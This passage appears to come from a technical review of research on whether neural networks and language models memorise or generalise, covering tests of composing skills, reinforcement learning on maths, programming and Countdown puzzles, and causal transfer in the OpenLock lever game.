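They then trained a small network to judge whether film reviews were positive or negative. In place of shape, they used the word "film", which is about equally common in both kinds of review. A network trained only on reviews without the word got 84% of the held-out reviews right, all of which contained it. A network also trained on reviews containing "film", but only ones with the opposite verdict to the held-out reviews, got 30.1% right.

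That is below the 50% expected from guessing, so a tie between exemplars can't be the whole explanation. The network also found the word easier to learn than the verdict. When the two were perfectly correlated in training, it classified only 19.7% of the held-out reviews by their verdict. To separate the two effects, Dasgupta and colleagues compared many pairs of features in photographs of faces, such as lipstick and an open mouth. A fall remained even for pairs in which neither feature was easier to learn. This fall disappeared when they used a different mix of training photographs in which the two features were just as strongly correlated, so correlation alone doesn't explain it either.

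As a result, extra data can make a network worse. A network that classified people as men or not got 60% of blond men right when none of the blond people in its training data were men, and 75% right when the researchers removed all the blond people from that data.

### Recall of motifs in new colours

A similar test for motifs can use a control group that gets the same practice on sequences without a fixed pattern. In the first experiment by Wu and colleagues, people watched a sequence of 12 colours and then reproduced it on a keyboard. Each sequence used two colours, six times each. One group's sequences always followed the pattern XYYY YYXX XXYX, and a second group's followed a different fixed pattern. The control group saw a new random arrangement each time. After 40 sequences, everyone was tested on both patterns in two new colours.

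People who had practised a pattern recalled it in the new colours about 16 percentage points more accurately than the control group. They were also about 5 points more accurate on the pattern they had not practised. So roughly a third of the benefit doesn't depend on knowing the particular pattern, and might come from having learned to look for one. Comparing the practised pattern only with the control group would overestimate the benefit of knowing that pattern.

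The researchers then compared people's recall with that of three models trained on the same sequences. The associative model learns which colour tends to follow which. The chunking model also joins frequent runs of colours into longer units. The motif model does both, but first recodes each sequence as Xs and Ys. The table shows how much of the trial-by-trial variation in people's average accuracy each model explained.

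| Model | During training | On transfer to new colours |
|---|---|---|
| Motif | 0.63 | 0.41 |
| Chunking | 0.02 | 0.08 |
| Associative | 0.003 | 0.05 |

The motif model is clearly the best of the three, but it recalled an unpractised pattern about 4 points less accurately than it would have after random practice, whereas people did better.

Redington and Chater's argument applies here too. The chunking model stores actual colours and has no way of matching them to new ones, so it was bound to do badly when the colours changed. A fairer comparison would use a model that stores runs of the old colours and matches each new colour to an old one during the test. The existing comparison shows that some recoding is necessary, but not whether people recode while they learn or only when they meet the new colours.

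A second experiment tested patterns with a slot, such as BXDF, where X can be any of three colours. One group practised sequences with the slot, while the control group practised sequences that never changed. The control group recalled its practice sequences 22 points more accurately, but the slot group was better at recalling new sequences with the same slot. A tester who looked only at the training scores would have chosen the group that transferred less well.

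*From Dionysius Emerges Apollo* (Wu, 2025) extends the approach to slots inside larger patterns and compares the resulting model with large language models and with people. Language models' training text is full of repeated patterns with slots, so good recall of BXDF wouldn't show that a model had learned the slot during the experiment. As an additional baseline, the tester would have to test the same model after an equally long prompt of random sequences and see how much worse it did.

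### When a network learns the relation "same"

For some tasks, we can calculate what a perfect memoriser would score. *Learning richness modulates equality reasoning in neural networks* (Tong and Pehlevan, 2025) does this for the task of deciding whether two symbols are the same or different. Each symbol is a list of *d* random numbers. The network trains on pairs made from a fixed set of *L* symbols, and every test pair uses symbols outside that set.

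A very small network can solve the task. If S₁ and S₂ are the sums of the numbers in the two symbols, four units are enough to calculate

f = |S₁ + S₂| − ρ|S₁ − S₂|

and to answer "same" whenever f is above zero. With two identical symbols, the second term vanishes and the answer is always right. With two different symbols, the answer is right with probability (2/π) arctan ρ, which is 94% when ρ is 10 and 99.4% when ρ is 100. Nothing in this solution refers to a particular symbol.

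Whether training finds a solution like this depends on what the researchers call learning richness, which is how much the network's internal responses to its inputs change during training. It can be adjusted through the scale of the network's output and the learning rate. In the rich regime, the responses change a lot, and the weights end up in much the same arrangement as in the four-unit solution. The theory gives the approximate accuracy on new symbols as

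1/2 + 1/2 Φ(√(2(L² − L) / (13(π − 2)))),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and L is at least 3. That comes to 91% after training with only three symbols and 97% with five. The length of the symbols, *d*, doesn't appear in the formula, and it made no difference in the simulations.

In the lazy regime, the network's internal responses hardly change during training. The network can still learn the task from statistical differences between "same" and "different" pairs, but it may need exhaustive training. At worst, the number of training symbols it needs grows with *d*², where *d* is the symbol length, so doubling the length could quadruple the number needed. Varying the number and length of training symbols separately can therefore help a tester distinguish a rich network from a lazy one, because a single accuracy score may be the same for both if the lazy network has had enough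 examples.

To calculate the memoriser's score, Tong and Pehlevan add noise to the symbols, so that two copies of the same symbol are no longer identical. Their ideal memoriser is the best possible decision rule if every symbol is a noisy copy of one from training. Their ideal generaliser is the best possible rule if symbols can be anything the random process might produce. With enough training symbols, rich networks matched the ideal generaliser. Lazier networks levelled off at lower scores, but with more noise they still tended to beat the ideal memoriser. Beating the memoriser therefore rules out pure storage of the training symbols, but a tester also needs the generaliser's score to show that a network has learned the relation well.

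The theory covers a simple two-layer network, but Tong and Pehlevan also tested that type of network on images. Richer networks needed fewer examples to learn to compare patterns of dots, or shapes that might be rotated. On photographs, where "same" meant belonging to the same category, the richest network did worst, possibly because it had fitted individual training images too closely. So a setting that helps a network find the relation in a clean task may encourage memorisation when the examples are few and complicated.

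### Trying out a test on models with known memorisation

A pure memoriser and an ideal generaliser mark the two ends of the scale, and most networks are probably somewhere in between. *Memory Dial* (April 2026) provides reference points between the two ends by training models with a set degree of memorisation. Testers know roughly how much each model memorises, so they can use the models to check a test before relying on it.

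Suppose a tester wants to use the 16 held-out pairings from the grid of eight operations. A network with reusable operations scores 96% on them, and one without any scores 12% if two of the pairings happen to give the same results as trained ones. If a network solved a share *m* of the problems by memory alone and the rest with reusable operations, its score would be

96% − *m* × 84%.

A network that scored 54% would then have *m* = 0.5. But this calculation assumes the score falls linearly as memorisation increases, and it might not. For instance, a network could memorise many training problems and still keep all eight operations intact.

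The tester can measure how scores actually change with memorisation by testing a series of models set to different degrees of it. If the scores barely change across the series, the test can't detect memorisation and the tester should drop it. If they fall steadily as memorisation increases, the test passes this first check, and the measured curve can replace the straight line.

The test must also distinguish memorisation from general weakness. To check this, the tester can train a second series of networks, keeping the memorisation setting constant but giving each network less training than the last, and give them the same test. If their scores fall in the same way, a low score could mean either that a network memorises or that it is generally weak. The tester could then look for a difference in where the errors occur, as with the individual pairings in the grid.

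A test that passes both checks may still fail on other models, because memorisation induced by a training setting may differ from memorisation that develops on its own. For example, trying a test on a model made to memorise whole problems would show whether the test detects lookup, but not whether it detects the reuse of fragments that gave Redington and Chater's models their high scores.

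## Training on hard problems and testing what carries over

Suppose a developer trains a language model on difficult problems and its score on them rises from 20% to 80%. To find out whether it has learned anything beyond those problems, researchers test it on new problems whose solutions need more steps or combine familiar steps in new ways. Complexity here means the number of steps in a solution and how those steps depend on one another.

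### Matching pieces of earlier computations

Dziri, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Faith and Fate*, proposed that language models solve complex problems by matching pieces of computation that occurred in their training. They represented each solution as a graph, with a node for every value and arrows from each value to the ones calculated from it. To multiply 7 by 49, for example, you work out 7 × 9 = 63, write down the 3 and carry the 6, work out 7 × 4 = 28, add the 6 to get 34, and put the 34 in front of the 3 to get 343. The depth of the graph is its longest chain of dependent steps, here four (63, the carried 6, 34, 343). Dividing the number of values by the depth gives a rough measure of how many values you must track at once. This graph has nine values, counting the three original digits, so the result is 2.25.

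The researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 on about 1.8 million multiplications, which covered most of the problems up to a certain size. It got nearly all the held-out problems of those sizes right but failed on problems with deeper or wider graphs. Training it to write out every step gave the same result. They also kept training long after the scores levelled off, which cost $50,000 for the version that wrote only the answer, but this didn't help either.

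Dziri and colleagues concluded that the model had memorised single steps but couldn't combine them correctly. They attributed its correct answers partly to training examples that contained the same partial computations. A general method would reuse such computations too, so the evidence that the model lacks one comes from its failure on larger graphs. That failure could partly come from occasional errors that build up over longer computations, although these alone would probably cause a more gradual decline.

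Some digits of a wrong answer can also be right without any real multiplication. To find out where this might happen, Dziri and colleagues measured how much a part X of the problem reveals about a part Y of the answer:

(H(Y) − H(Y | X)) / H(Y),

where H(Y) is the uncertainty about Y (its entropy) and H(Y | X) is the uncertainty that remains once you know X. The result is between 0 and 1. It is 1 when Y is the last digit of a product and X is the last digits of the two factors, because a 7 and a 9 always give a 3. The models learned this shortcut and several like it, so a few correct digits in a long product are not evidence that the model can multiply.

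GPT-3 learned by reproducing correct answers, and later work suggests that this was part of the problem. He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, trained a small model on sequences of insertions and deletions in lists and similar structures. When the model learned by reproducing worked solutions, it did well on sequences of familiar length but much worse on longer ones. It did better on the longer ones when trained with reinforcement learning.

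### Harder, combined and unfamiliar problems

Sun, Hu and colleagues (2025) wrote 40 problem generators for *OMEGA*, covering arithmetic, algebra, combinatorics, number theory, geometry and logic puzzles. They used the generators to build three tests of what carries over from training.

| Test | Training problems | Test problem |
|---|---|---|
| Exploratory (harder versions of a known problem) | Count the rectangles formed by the sides and diagonals of a regular octagon | Do the same for a regular dodecagon |
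| Compositional (combinations of known skills) | Find the highest common factor of 21385 and 2961; find the real roots of a cubic | Find the greatest common divisor of x⁵ + x³ − x² − 1 and x⁴ − 3x² − 4 |
| Transformative (problems that need a new approach) | Count the five-letter words you can make from three Cs, two As and two Ts | Count the n-letter words you can make from n − 1 copies each of A, B and C |

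In the last row, you can solve the training problem by considering words with one, two and three Cs separately. This is impractical when n could be any number. It is much easier to count all 3ⁿ strings of the three letters and subtract the three that use only one letter, which gives 3ⁿ − 3.

The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model with seven billion weights, by reinforcement learning on 1,000 problems for each test. In the exploratory test, they trained it on the two lowest levels of complexity. On logic puzzles, it started at about 30% and gained 61 percentage points on the trained levels and 53 on harder puzzles. On geometry, it started below 15% and gained 31 points on the trained levels but only 8 on harder problems.

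The gains also disappeared as complexity increased. For highest common factors, training on levels 1 and 2 raised accuracy on level 3 from 6% to 10%. Accuracy on level 5 stayed at 3% even after training on levels 1 to 4.

In the compositional test, the model often learned the separate skills well. On one kind of rotating-polygon problem, it started at 13% and gained nearly 70 points. On problems that combined two skills, it usually gained a few points at most, and on the greatest common divisor of two polynomials it gained nothing.

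The polynomial example is harder than it looks. The two polynomials factor into (x² + 1)(x³ − 1) and (x² + 1)(x² − 4), so their greatest common divisor is x² + 1, which has no real roots. A model that found all the real roots of both polynomials would find none in common. To find the divisor, it must divide the polynomials or factor them in some other way, and neither of the skills it practised teaches this directly. A model may therefore fail because it lacks a skill, as well as because it cannot combine the skills it has.

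For the two combinations with the largest gains, 7.5 and 15 points, Sun and colleagues repeated the training but replaced one or both of the original skills with related ones. Replacing one skill reduced the gain substantially, and replacing both often removed or reversed it. So these gains came from practising the skills each combination needed, not just from doing more mathematics.

In the transformative test, accuracy after training was often 0%. The one clear improvement was 10 points, and the model's written solutions showed that it was still using the old approach, which happened to work on some of the easier problems. On a test about matrix rank, the model scored 70% before training. Training raised its score on familiar matrix problems by 56 points but lowered its score on unfamiliar ones by 30, a loss that testing only the familiar problems would have missed.

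Sun and colleagues also tested four leading models of early 2025 without further training, and the models' accuracy fell towards zero on the most complex problems. A low score on such problems doesn't always mean that a model lacks the method. When DeepSeek-R1, one of the four, got matrix ranks wrong, calculation made up about 65% of its written reasoning at the lowest level of complexity and less than 40% at the highest. The rest was increasingly guesswork, even though the model's calculations were more accurate on the harder problems.

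### Combining skills in a program

Several of the same researchers moved the three tests from mathematics to programming. In *RL Grokking Recipe*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) asked Qwen3-4B-Instruct, an open model with four billion weights, to write programs that simulate balls bouncing inside a container. They checked the programs' results against those of a physics engine. The training set had six kinds of problem, with 1,000 problems of each kind. Each kind had a single complication, such as a rotating container, a moving container or gravity.

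| Test after reinforcement learning | Programs that passed every check |
|---|---|
| New problems at the trained level | 70–85% |
| Harder versions: easy | 50–75% |
| Harder versions: medium | 15–50% |
| Harder versions: hard | Under 10% |
| Some new combinations of two complications | 60–70% |
| Qualitatively new motion, such as perfectly periodic bouncing | Near zero |

Before training, the model scored near zero on the new combinations. If it handles each complication correctly 70% to 85% of the time, independently of the other, it should handle both correctly 49% to 72% of the time. The actual score of 60% to 70% is about what you would expect if combining them caused no extra difficulty. This comparison is rough, because all the programs share the code for collisions and the errors are unlikely to be independent.

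Sun and colleagues explain the contrast with *OMEGA* by saying that a program for a rotating, moving container can handle each complication with a separate piece of code, whereas a mathematical problem may require a new idea that links the two skills. This seems plausible, and programs also have the advantage that the computer carries out the steps exactly.

The failure on periodic motion is more puzzling. A correct simulation should work for any starting position, so a ball that bounces straight up and down shouldn't need a new method. The researchers say such problems require the model to discover new invariants, quantities that stay constant during the motion. Another possibility is that the programs were accurate only for ordinary paths. A tester could check this by running the failed programs from slightly different starting positions.

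In a second experiment, the researchers used puzzles based on the old computer game Manufactoria and invented a new programming language for the solutions. In one family of puzzles, the model had to write a program that accepts a coloured tape if the tape contains a given sequence, such as GGRBB. The untrained model solved none of these puzzles, even with 128 attempts at each.

Ordinary reinforcement learning didn't help at first, because the method learns from differences in reward between several attempts at the same problem, and there are no differences when every attempt fails. So the researchers began by rewarding the model for the share of checks that a program passed, then switched to rewarding only complete solutions. The success rate stayed below 1% for about 450 more training steps, then rose suddenly and ended at 100% on 100 held-out puzzles.

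Those puzzles differed from the training puzzles only in the sequence of colours. The model had therefore learned a pattern with a slot for the sequence, which is more than memorising instances but much less than learning to program in the new language. On a harder family of puzzles, the model found no complete solutions, even with the reward for partial success.

The researchers also tried preparing the model with other puzzles, without the reward for partial success. After practising puzzles about recognising patterns of colours, the model went on to master the sequence puzzles almost completely, but its scores stayed low when it had instead practised puzzles in which the colours stood for the digits of a number. This comparison is useful evidence of transfer because both groups of practice puzzles use the same language and are about equally hard, so neither language nor difficulty can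 explain the difference.

### New combinations without extra length

Combining two skills usually takes more steps than using either skill alone. In *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, Park, Kaur and Arora (2025) separated combining skills from taking more steps by using Countdown, a game in which the player uses arithmetic on given numbers to reach a target. With 1, 3, 4 and 6 and a target of 24, one answer is 6 ÷ (1 − 3 ÷ 4). Replacing the numbers with letters gives the pattern A/(B − C/D), which can be drawn as a tree with an operation at each branching point.

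Most Countdown datasets contain far more of some patterns than others. A program that builds expressions at random can arrive at A + B + C + D in 120 ways but at A/(B − C/D) in only one. Park and colleagues therefore chose the pattern first, then looked for numbers to fit it, so that each pattern occurred about equally often.

Three sizes of Qwen2.5 were trained by reinforcement learning on puzzles with three or four numbers. The table shows the share of held-out puzzles solved at least once in 32 attempts.

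| Model size | 3 numbers | 4 numbers | 5 numbers (untrained length) | 6 numbers (untrained length) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion weights | 100% | 94% | 68% | 41% |
| 3 billion weights | 100% | 95% | 68% | 45% |
| 7 billion weights | 100% | 98% | 75% | 45% |

The longer puzzles also need patterns that were absent from training, because a tree for five numbers can't match one for four. To test new combinations at a familiar length, the researchers removed the pattern A/B + C from the training data, along with every four-number pattern that extends it. Before this training, the model could already write expressions with these patterns, but it rarely wrote them for the puzzles they solve. After training on the remaining patterns, the smallest model solved puzzles using the missing ones, first the three-number pattern and later its extensions.

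This rules out the possibility that the model only reuses complete patterns from training, but it could still be reusing smaller pieces, since training included divisions and additions in other arrangements. The model can also try several expressions before it answers, and a systematic search would sometimes find a pattern missing from training without any special practice. The result is still evidence of something more general than stored solutions, because systematic search is itself a reusable method.

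The arrangement of the steps mattered as well as their number. For four-number expressions whose final operation is division, the next table shows how often the model's answers of each shape were correct.

| Shape | 1.5 billion weights | 3 billion weights | 7 billion weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two numbers on each side | 88% | 85% | 91% |
| Three numbers on the left | 77% | 77% | 83% |
| Three numbers on the right, as in A/(B − C/D) | 61% | 76% | 80% |

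Park and colleagues think the last shape is hard because the model has to write "A divided by" before it has worked out what comes next, which they call a fundamental barrier for models that write from left to right. The largest model's results make that doubtful. Its scores on the last two shapes differ by only three points for division, and for subtraction it scores higher with three numbers on the right (86%) than with three on the left (84%).

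### Learning the separate skills first

Supervised training can also fail in a way that resembles memorisation at a higher level. In *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite*, Cheng, Yin and colleagues (2025) invented thousands of biographies and trained a model with 1.5 billion weights to remember some of the facts, while other facts appeared only in the prompt. For instance, to find the occupation of the business partner of a magazine's new chief editor, the model might read in the prompt who the editor is and have to remember who the partner is and what the partner does.

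The researchers call a chain such as "chief editor, business partner, occupation" a path. They trained the model to reproduce worked answers, then tested it on questions that needed both sources of information.

| Training questions | Familiar path | New path made of familiar relations | Path with a new relation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each question uses one source | 35% | 28% | 24% |
| Each question uses both sources | 90% | 76% | 18% |

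Cheng and colleagues conclude that training directly on the combined questions led the model to memorise paths. But even on familiar paths, the test questions were about different people, so the model hadn't memorised the instances. A stored path is itself a small motif with a slot for the person. The model also scored 76% on new paths, which is high for a model that only stores paths.

The sharp drop came with new relations, which had never appeared in a training question. Other results in the paper suggest that much of the difficulty is in recalling facts. With new relations, a model trained to answer from the prompt alone scored 70%, while one trained to answer from memory alone scored 4%. So the model may have failed to recall the relevant facts, whether or not it could have combined them.

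The researchers then used reinforcement learning on 12,800 combined questions. A model that had already learned to use both sources separately nearly doubled its scores on all three kinds of path. Models that had learned only one of the two skills improved much less. As a control, the researchers trained other models on a small share of the combined questions until they had about the same starting scores. These models barely improved with reinforcement learning, so the starting score doesn't explain the first model's gain.

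After reinforcement learning, the model also made its first mistake later in the path. On questions it got wrong both before and after, the first mistake typically moved from 18.5% of the way along, where it was usually in reading a fact from the prompt, to 71.8%, where it was usually in recalling a fact from memory. This is better evidence than the score alone that the model had learned to link facts from the prompt with facts from memory.

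Cheng and colleagues go further and argue that reinforcement learning created a new skill. Even with up to 512 attempts at each question, the version of the model without reinforcement learning never caught up. But a model with a 1 in 10,000 chance of answering correctly on each attempt will succeed within 512 attempts only 5% of the time, so the skill may have already been present but very rarely used.

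### Practising single steps

He and colleagues found that practice on separate skills did little for tasks that combine them. They trained one copy of a model with four billion weights on single operations, such as inserting 4 at position 2 in the list [1, 2, 3] to get [1, 2, 4, 3] (positions start at 0). They trained another copy on sequences of operations, such as that insertion followed by deleting the item at position 0 and inserting 5 at position 1, which gives [2, 5, 4, 3]. The first copy often got better at single operations but improved little on sequences. The second got better at sequences and roughly matched the first on single operations.

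They offer a mathematical explanation. Suppose a model gets a single step wrong with probability ε, averaged over the mixture of steps in its training. The probability that it fails a task with T steps is then at most

C × ε.

To find C, you divide the average number of times the task needs each kind of step by that step's share of the training mixture, and take the largest result. If a task has 20 steps in the same mixture as training, C is 20, so a model with a 1% error rate fails at most 20% of the time. But if one kind of step, such as deleting from a list that the model has just changed, occurs twice per task and makes up only 1% of training, C is at least 200. The upper limit on the failure rate is then at least 200%, which guarantees nothing.

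The theory explains why a model that is good at single steps may still fail on sequences, but it doesn't predict that the model will fail. It also gives a reason why success on sequences can carry over to single steps. If a mistake in the first step always ruins the answer, a model that gets whole sequences right must usually get the first step right too.

Both copies had the same number of training steps, but each training sequence contained five to ten operations, so the second copy got more practice at each operation. In one of the harder tasks, building a segment tree, the model repeatedly splits a list in half, summarises each part and merges the summaries. On the whole task, the accuracy of the copy trained on individual steps soon fell to near zero as lists got longer, while the copy trained on whole trees did much better. A lack of practice at individual steps can't explain this difference,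 because all versions of the model got nearly all of those steps right.

The same experiment shows that a model can have all the separate skills without being able to combine them, but it is weaker evidence about whether learning new skills separately would help. A model that already gets nearly every step right receives the same reward for nearly every attempt, so reinforcement learning on those steps can teach it very little.

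He and colleagues also took the copies trained on combined tasks and tested them on problems that needed an unfamiliar skill. After learning to build search trees that sort single numbers, the model improved only slightly at building trees that sort points in two dimensions. Direct training on the two-dimensional trees helped far more. Gains were also modest on familiar problems rewritten as stories about booking medical appointments or travelling between planets, where the model first had to work out which problem the story described.

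### Why the results differ

Much of the disagreement disappears once the studies are arranged by whether training included any combinations at all.

| Study | Combinations in reinforcement learning | Result on the combinations tested |
|---|---|---|
| *OMEGA* | None | Little or no gain in most cases |
| He and colleagues, single operations | None | Little gain |
| *RL Grokking Recipe* | None | 60–70% on some combinations |
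| Park and colleagues | Many, but not the ones tested | Solves puzzles with the missing patterns |
| Cheng and colleagues, both skills learned first | Many, but not all the ones tested | Nearly double the starting score |
| He and colleagues, sequences | Many | Large gains, including on longer sequences |

Cheng and colleagues and He and colleagues therefore agree more than you would expect from their titles. In both studies, a model that had the separate skills did poorly on combined tasks until it had practised some of them. Kong and colleagues' results on string puzzles are consistent with this, since practising the missing operations inside combinations helped much more than practising them singly. The bouncing-ball programs are the exception, probably because code for separate complications is unusually easy to combine.

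The result also depends on what the model could do before training. Reinforcement learning strengthens attempts that succeed, so it needs some full or partial successes to begin with. The small Countdown model could already write the missing patterns and mainly had to learn when to use them. In the transformative problems, the model needed an approach that it rarely or never tried, and the training problems rewarded it for continuing with the old one. This would also explain why its score on unfamiliar matrix problems went down.

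Some of the failures may be due to short training. He and colleagues trained for only 30 steps, whereas the Manufactoria model made almost no visible progress for about 450 steps and then improved suddenly. Someone who stopped after 400 would have concluded that it couldn't learn the task. But He and colleagues' model improved greatly in 30 steps when it trained on sequences, so the two kinds of practice do differ at that length of training, though longer training might narrow the difference.

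All the reinforcement learning experiments in these five studies used open models with 0.5 to 8 billion weights, and mostly one narrow kind of task at a time. Within that range, model size had little effect on the pattern of results. Cheng and colleagues found that learning the separate skills first gave the same advantage in models with 0.5, 1.5 and 3 billion weights. Evidence from larger models is indirect. Park and colleagues found that proofs with most of the work in the second part made up 29% of the output of a theorem-proving model with 32 billion weights, compared with 35% of the examples it had learned from before reinforcement learning. That matches the difficulty in Countdown, but other differences between the examples and the output could have caused it.

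Small models' successes are more likely than their failures to hold for larger models, because a small model may fail only because it is too small or has had too little training. When one solves puzzles with a pattern left out of its training, it shows that reinforcement learning can produce reusable skills. But neither result shows what a large model has learned from a vast and varied collection of problems. The large model's developer can find out by leaving a few combinations out of its training and testing it on them afterwards.

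## Testing whether a learned causal structure transfers

A model may also carry a task's causal structure over to new tasks. In the first half of a test for this, the tester changes the task's appearance but keeps its causal structure, for example by moving the switches on a control panel without rewiring them. A model that has learned the structure should master the new panel faster than one without earlier practice. In the second half, the panel looks the same, but the tester changes what the switches do. The model should make mistakes at first, detect that the old structure no longer fits, and change its approach. A model that had only stored which switches to press would gain nothing in the first half and keep pressing the old switches in the second.

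A tester needs to measure both how fast the learner learns the new panel and how fast it adapts to new wiring, because either result alone could have another explanation. The learner may learn the new panel faster because of general practice with panels, and it may adapt quickly to new wiring because it starts from scratch every time.

### A locked room with seven levers

Edmonds, Kubricht and colleagues (2018) introduced OpenLock, a computer game for this kind of test, in *Human Causal Transfer*. The player has to open a locked door in a virtual room with seven levers. The player isn't told that the grey levers belong to the lock and the white ones never move. Each attempt consists of three actions, such as pushing two levers and then the door, after which the room resets. The player has 30 attempts to find every sequence that opens the door.

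The grey levers follow one of two structures:

- **Common cause:** one lever frees all the others, and any of those unlocks the door. If A is the special lever, the solutions are A–B–door and A–C–door.
- **Common effect:** any of the other levers frees the special one, which unlocks the door. The solutions are B–A–door and C–A–door.

A fourth grey lever adds a third solution to each structure. The player has to find every solution because a single one fits both structures.

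Suppose a player enters a common-cause room with grey levers at the top, left and bottom, where the left one is special. A good first game might go like this:

1. The player pushes the top lever and then a white one, and neither moves. The left lever does move, but that uses up the three actions.
2. The player pushes the left lever, then the top one, then the door, which opens.
3. The player pushes the left lever, then the bottom one, then the door, and has found both solutions.

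The next rooms have the same structure, but the levers are in different places. After six of these rooms, the player enters one with four grey levers and finds that pushing A and then B unlocks the door. A player who expects a common cause will keep A and change the second lever. If the room has a common cause, the next two attempts will both succeed. In that same room, a player who expects a common effect will keep B and start with C, which won't move. This failure shows that the structure isn't a common effect. A player who remembers only "left, then top" can't use that memory, because the levers have moved.

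### Results for people and reinforcement learning agents

In the 2018 experiment, 240 students played the game in six groups of 40. Two groups played only four-lever rooms. The other four groups practised on six three-lever rooms with one structure, then played a four-lever room with either the same structure or the other one. The students who switched structures are a matched control for those who didn't, because both had the same amount of practice and faced the same kind of final room.

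Students who had practised on the same causal structure needed fewer attempts, whether that structure was a common cause (p = 0.01) or a common effect (p < 0.001). This is good evidence that people carry the structure over. But the final room also had an extra lever and a new arrangement, so the experiment doesn't quite match the second half of the test.

Edmonds and colleagues also trained a reinforcement learning agent, a neural network that estimates which action will bring the most reward in each state. It had 300 attempts per room and went through the training rooms 100 times. In the final common-cause rooms, it opened the door in about 30% of attempts whichever structure it had practised. In the common-effect rooms, it succeeded in 42% of attempts after practising the same structure and 16% after practising the other. The researchers concluded that the agent had formed no useful abstraction.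 The common-cause result supports this, but the gap in the common-effect rooms resembles the one in people and is hard to interpret without knowing how much these figures vary between training runs.

*Theory-based Causal Transfer* (Edmonds, Ma and colleagues, 2019) tested six other reinforcement learning methods, which did little better. The agents had 700 attempts per room and went through both the training rooms and the final rooms 200 times. Without earlier practice, the best of them learned to solve four-lever rooms in about 10 attempts with a common cause and 25 with a common effect. Practice on three-lever rooms helped only one method, on one of the two structures, and made the agent worse in every other case.

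The form of the input is probably part of the reason. The agents received a list of 16 yes-or-no values, with fixed places for each lever position, so a familiar structure in a new arrangement looked like an entirely new state. They also had no record of the solutions they had already found. In the 2018 experiment, adding the number of solutions found to the input made no difference, but an agent can't work out from the number alone which solutions it has found. An experiment using a network with a memory of its earlier attempts would test abstraction more fairly.

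The 2019 paper also describes a model that is not a neural network and has two parts. One part learns which colours, positions and actions tend to go with movement, and so finds out about the grey levers. The other assigns probabilities to three kinds of structure (a simple chain, a common cause and a common effect) and updates them after each room. To choose an action, the model combines the two:

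probability that a step is useful ∝ probability that it moves something × probability that it belongs to a solution.

The first factor depends on colour, position and action. The second depends on the model's beliefs about the structure and the solutions it has already found.

This model played each room only once, with 30 attempts, as people did. In the final common-effect room, it did better after practice on the same structure (p = 0.004). In the common-cause room, the earlier structure made no significant difference for the model (p = 0.44), but it did for people. Edmonds and colleagues gave the model the possible structures in advance, so it only had to choose between them. Its success shows that having these structures in advance can be enough for transfer, but not how a network could learn them from experience.

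### Language models in the same rooms

In *Grounding Before Generalizing*, Xiang, Ma and colleagues (2026) tested four language models on four-lever rooms. In the first experiment, each run used a single room. The prompt described the levers in words, listed every action so far with its result, and gave the number of solutions left to find. The researchers ran each model about 30 times on each structure and compared the results with people's results from 2018.

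The second experiment tested transfer. It had 240 runs (four models, two structures and 30 runs of each), and the prompt also contained all three solutions to an earlier room with the same structure but a different arrangement of levers. A solution read, for example, "Push LOWERLEFT lever, then push UPPERLEFT lever, then try door". The researchers measured the benefit as

efficiency gain = (attempts without earlier solutions − attempts with them) / attempts without them.

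The test in people compares those who started with a four-lever room to those who first practised on three-lever rooms with the same structure.

| | All solutions found, common cause | All solutions found, common effect | Average attempts, first experiment | Average attempts, transfer | Efficiency gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 65% | 65% | 20.7 | 13.9 | 33.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 67% | 15.8 | 17.4 | −10.5% |
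| Claude-4.5-Sonnet | 68% | 87% | 15.7 | 12.9 | 17.9% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 100% | 100% | 9.1 | 7.3 | 19.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 97% | 86% | 19.4 | 17.3 | 10.5% |

In the first experiment, every model except DeepSeek needed significantly fewer attempts than people. But when three of the models received images instead of text, GPT-5.2's success rate fell to 39% with a common cause and 10% with a common effect. Claude's success rate also fell, while Gemini still found every solution but needed about two more attempts. Some of the apparent difficulty with causal structure is therefore difficulty interpreting the images.

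Xiang and colleagues also point out that the models did better with one structure than with the other, while the people they were compared with in the first experiment did not. They suggest that the models rely on rules of thumb. But Edmonds and colleagues found that students, after practice, needed more attempts with a common effect. GPT-5.2 and Gemini also did worse with that structure, so they resemble people in this respect. Claude did better with a common effect, though the difference in its number of attempts wasn't significant.

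In the transfer experiment, only Gemini's gain was statistically significant. Claude's and DeepSeek's gains each had p = 0.09, so the experiment doesn't rule out a modest benefit for them. The formula also makes it harder for a strong player to show a large gain. Finding three solutions takes at least three attempts, so people could have saved at most 17.7 attempts and Gemini 6.1. People saved 39% of that maximum and Gemini 29%, a smaller gap than between the 33% and 19% the formula gives.

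Xiang and colleagues base their main argument on when practice helped. People with practice found their first solution in 5.0 attempts on average, compared with 9.0 without it. None of the models found its first solution significantly faster with practice, but Gemini found its second in 1.1 attempts instead of 3.3, and DeepSeek in 5.6 instead of 7.5. The researchers infer that people use the learned structure from the start, whereas a model must first work out how the new room matches the old one, a step they call "environmental grounding". They consider this a qualitative difference between people and current models.

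### When knowing the structure helps

Contrary to this argument's assumption, knowing the structure doesn't help a player find the first solution if the player reasons perfectly and knows which four levers are active. Suppose each attempt consists of two levers and the door, the special lever is equally likely to be any of the four, and the player begins by pushing A and then B.

| Special lever | Attempts to first solution, common cause | Attempts to first solution, common effect |
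|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2 |
| B | 2 | 1 |
| C | 2 | 2 |
| D | 3 | 3 |
| Average | 2 | 2 |

The player doesn't need to know the structure to get these numbers, because the levers' movements show what to do next. If A stays still and B moves, pushing B and then A will open the door under either structure. If neither moves, the room must have a common cause, and the player should start with C. If A moves but pushing B next doesn't open the door, the room must have a common effect, and the player should try A and then C.

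The structure becomes useful after the first solution, when the player can use it to work out which of the two levers to keep. A player who knows the structure needs one attempt to find the second solution, and Gemini's average was close to that. This looks more like evidence that Gemini transferred the structure than that it couldn't. Gemini may have copied a pattern from the written solutions, but that pattern is itself a motif, with one lever fixed in its place in the sequence and a slot for the other lever.

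People may have found their first solutions faster simply because they learned, during six practice rooms, that white levers never move. Someone who tries pairs of levers at random, without repeating any, needs an average of 10.75 attempts to find the first solution with all seven levers, but 3.25 with just the four grey ones. Learning to ignore the white levers could therefore account for the whole fall from 9.0 to 5.0 attempts.

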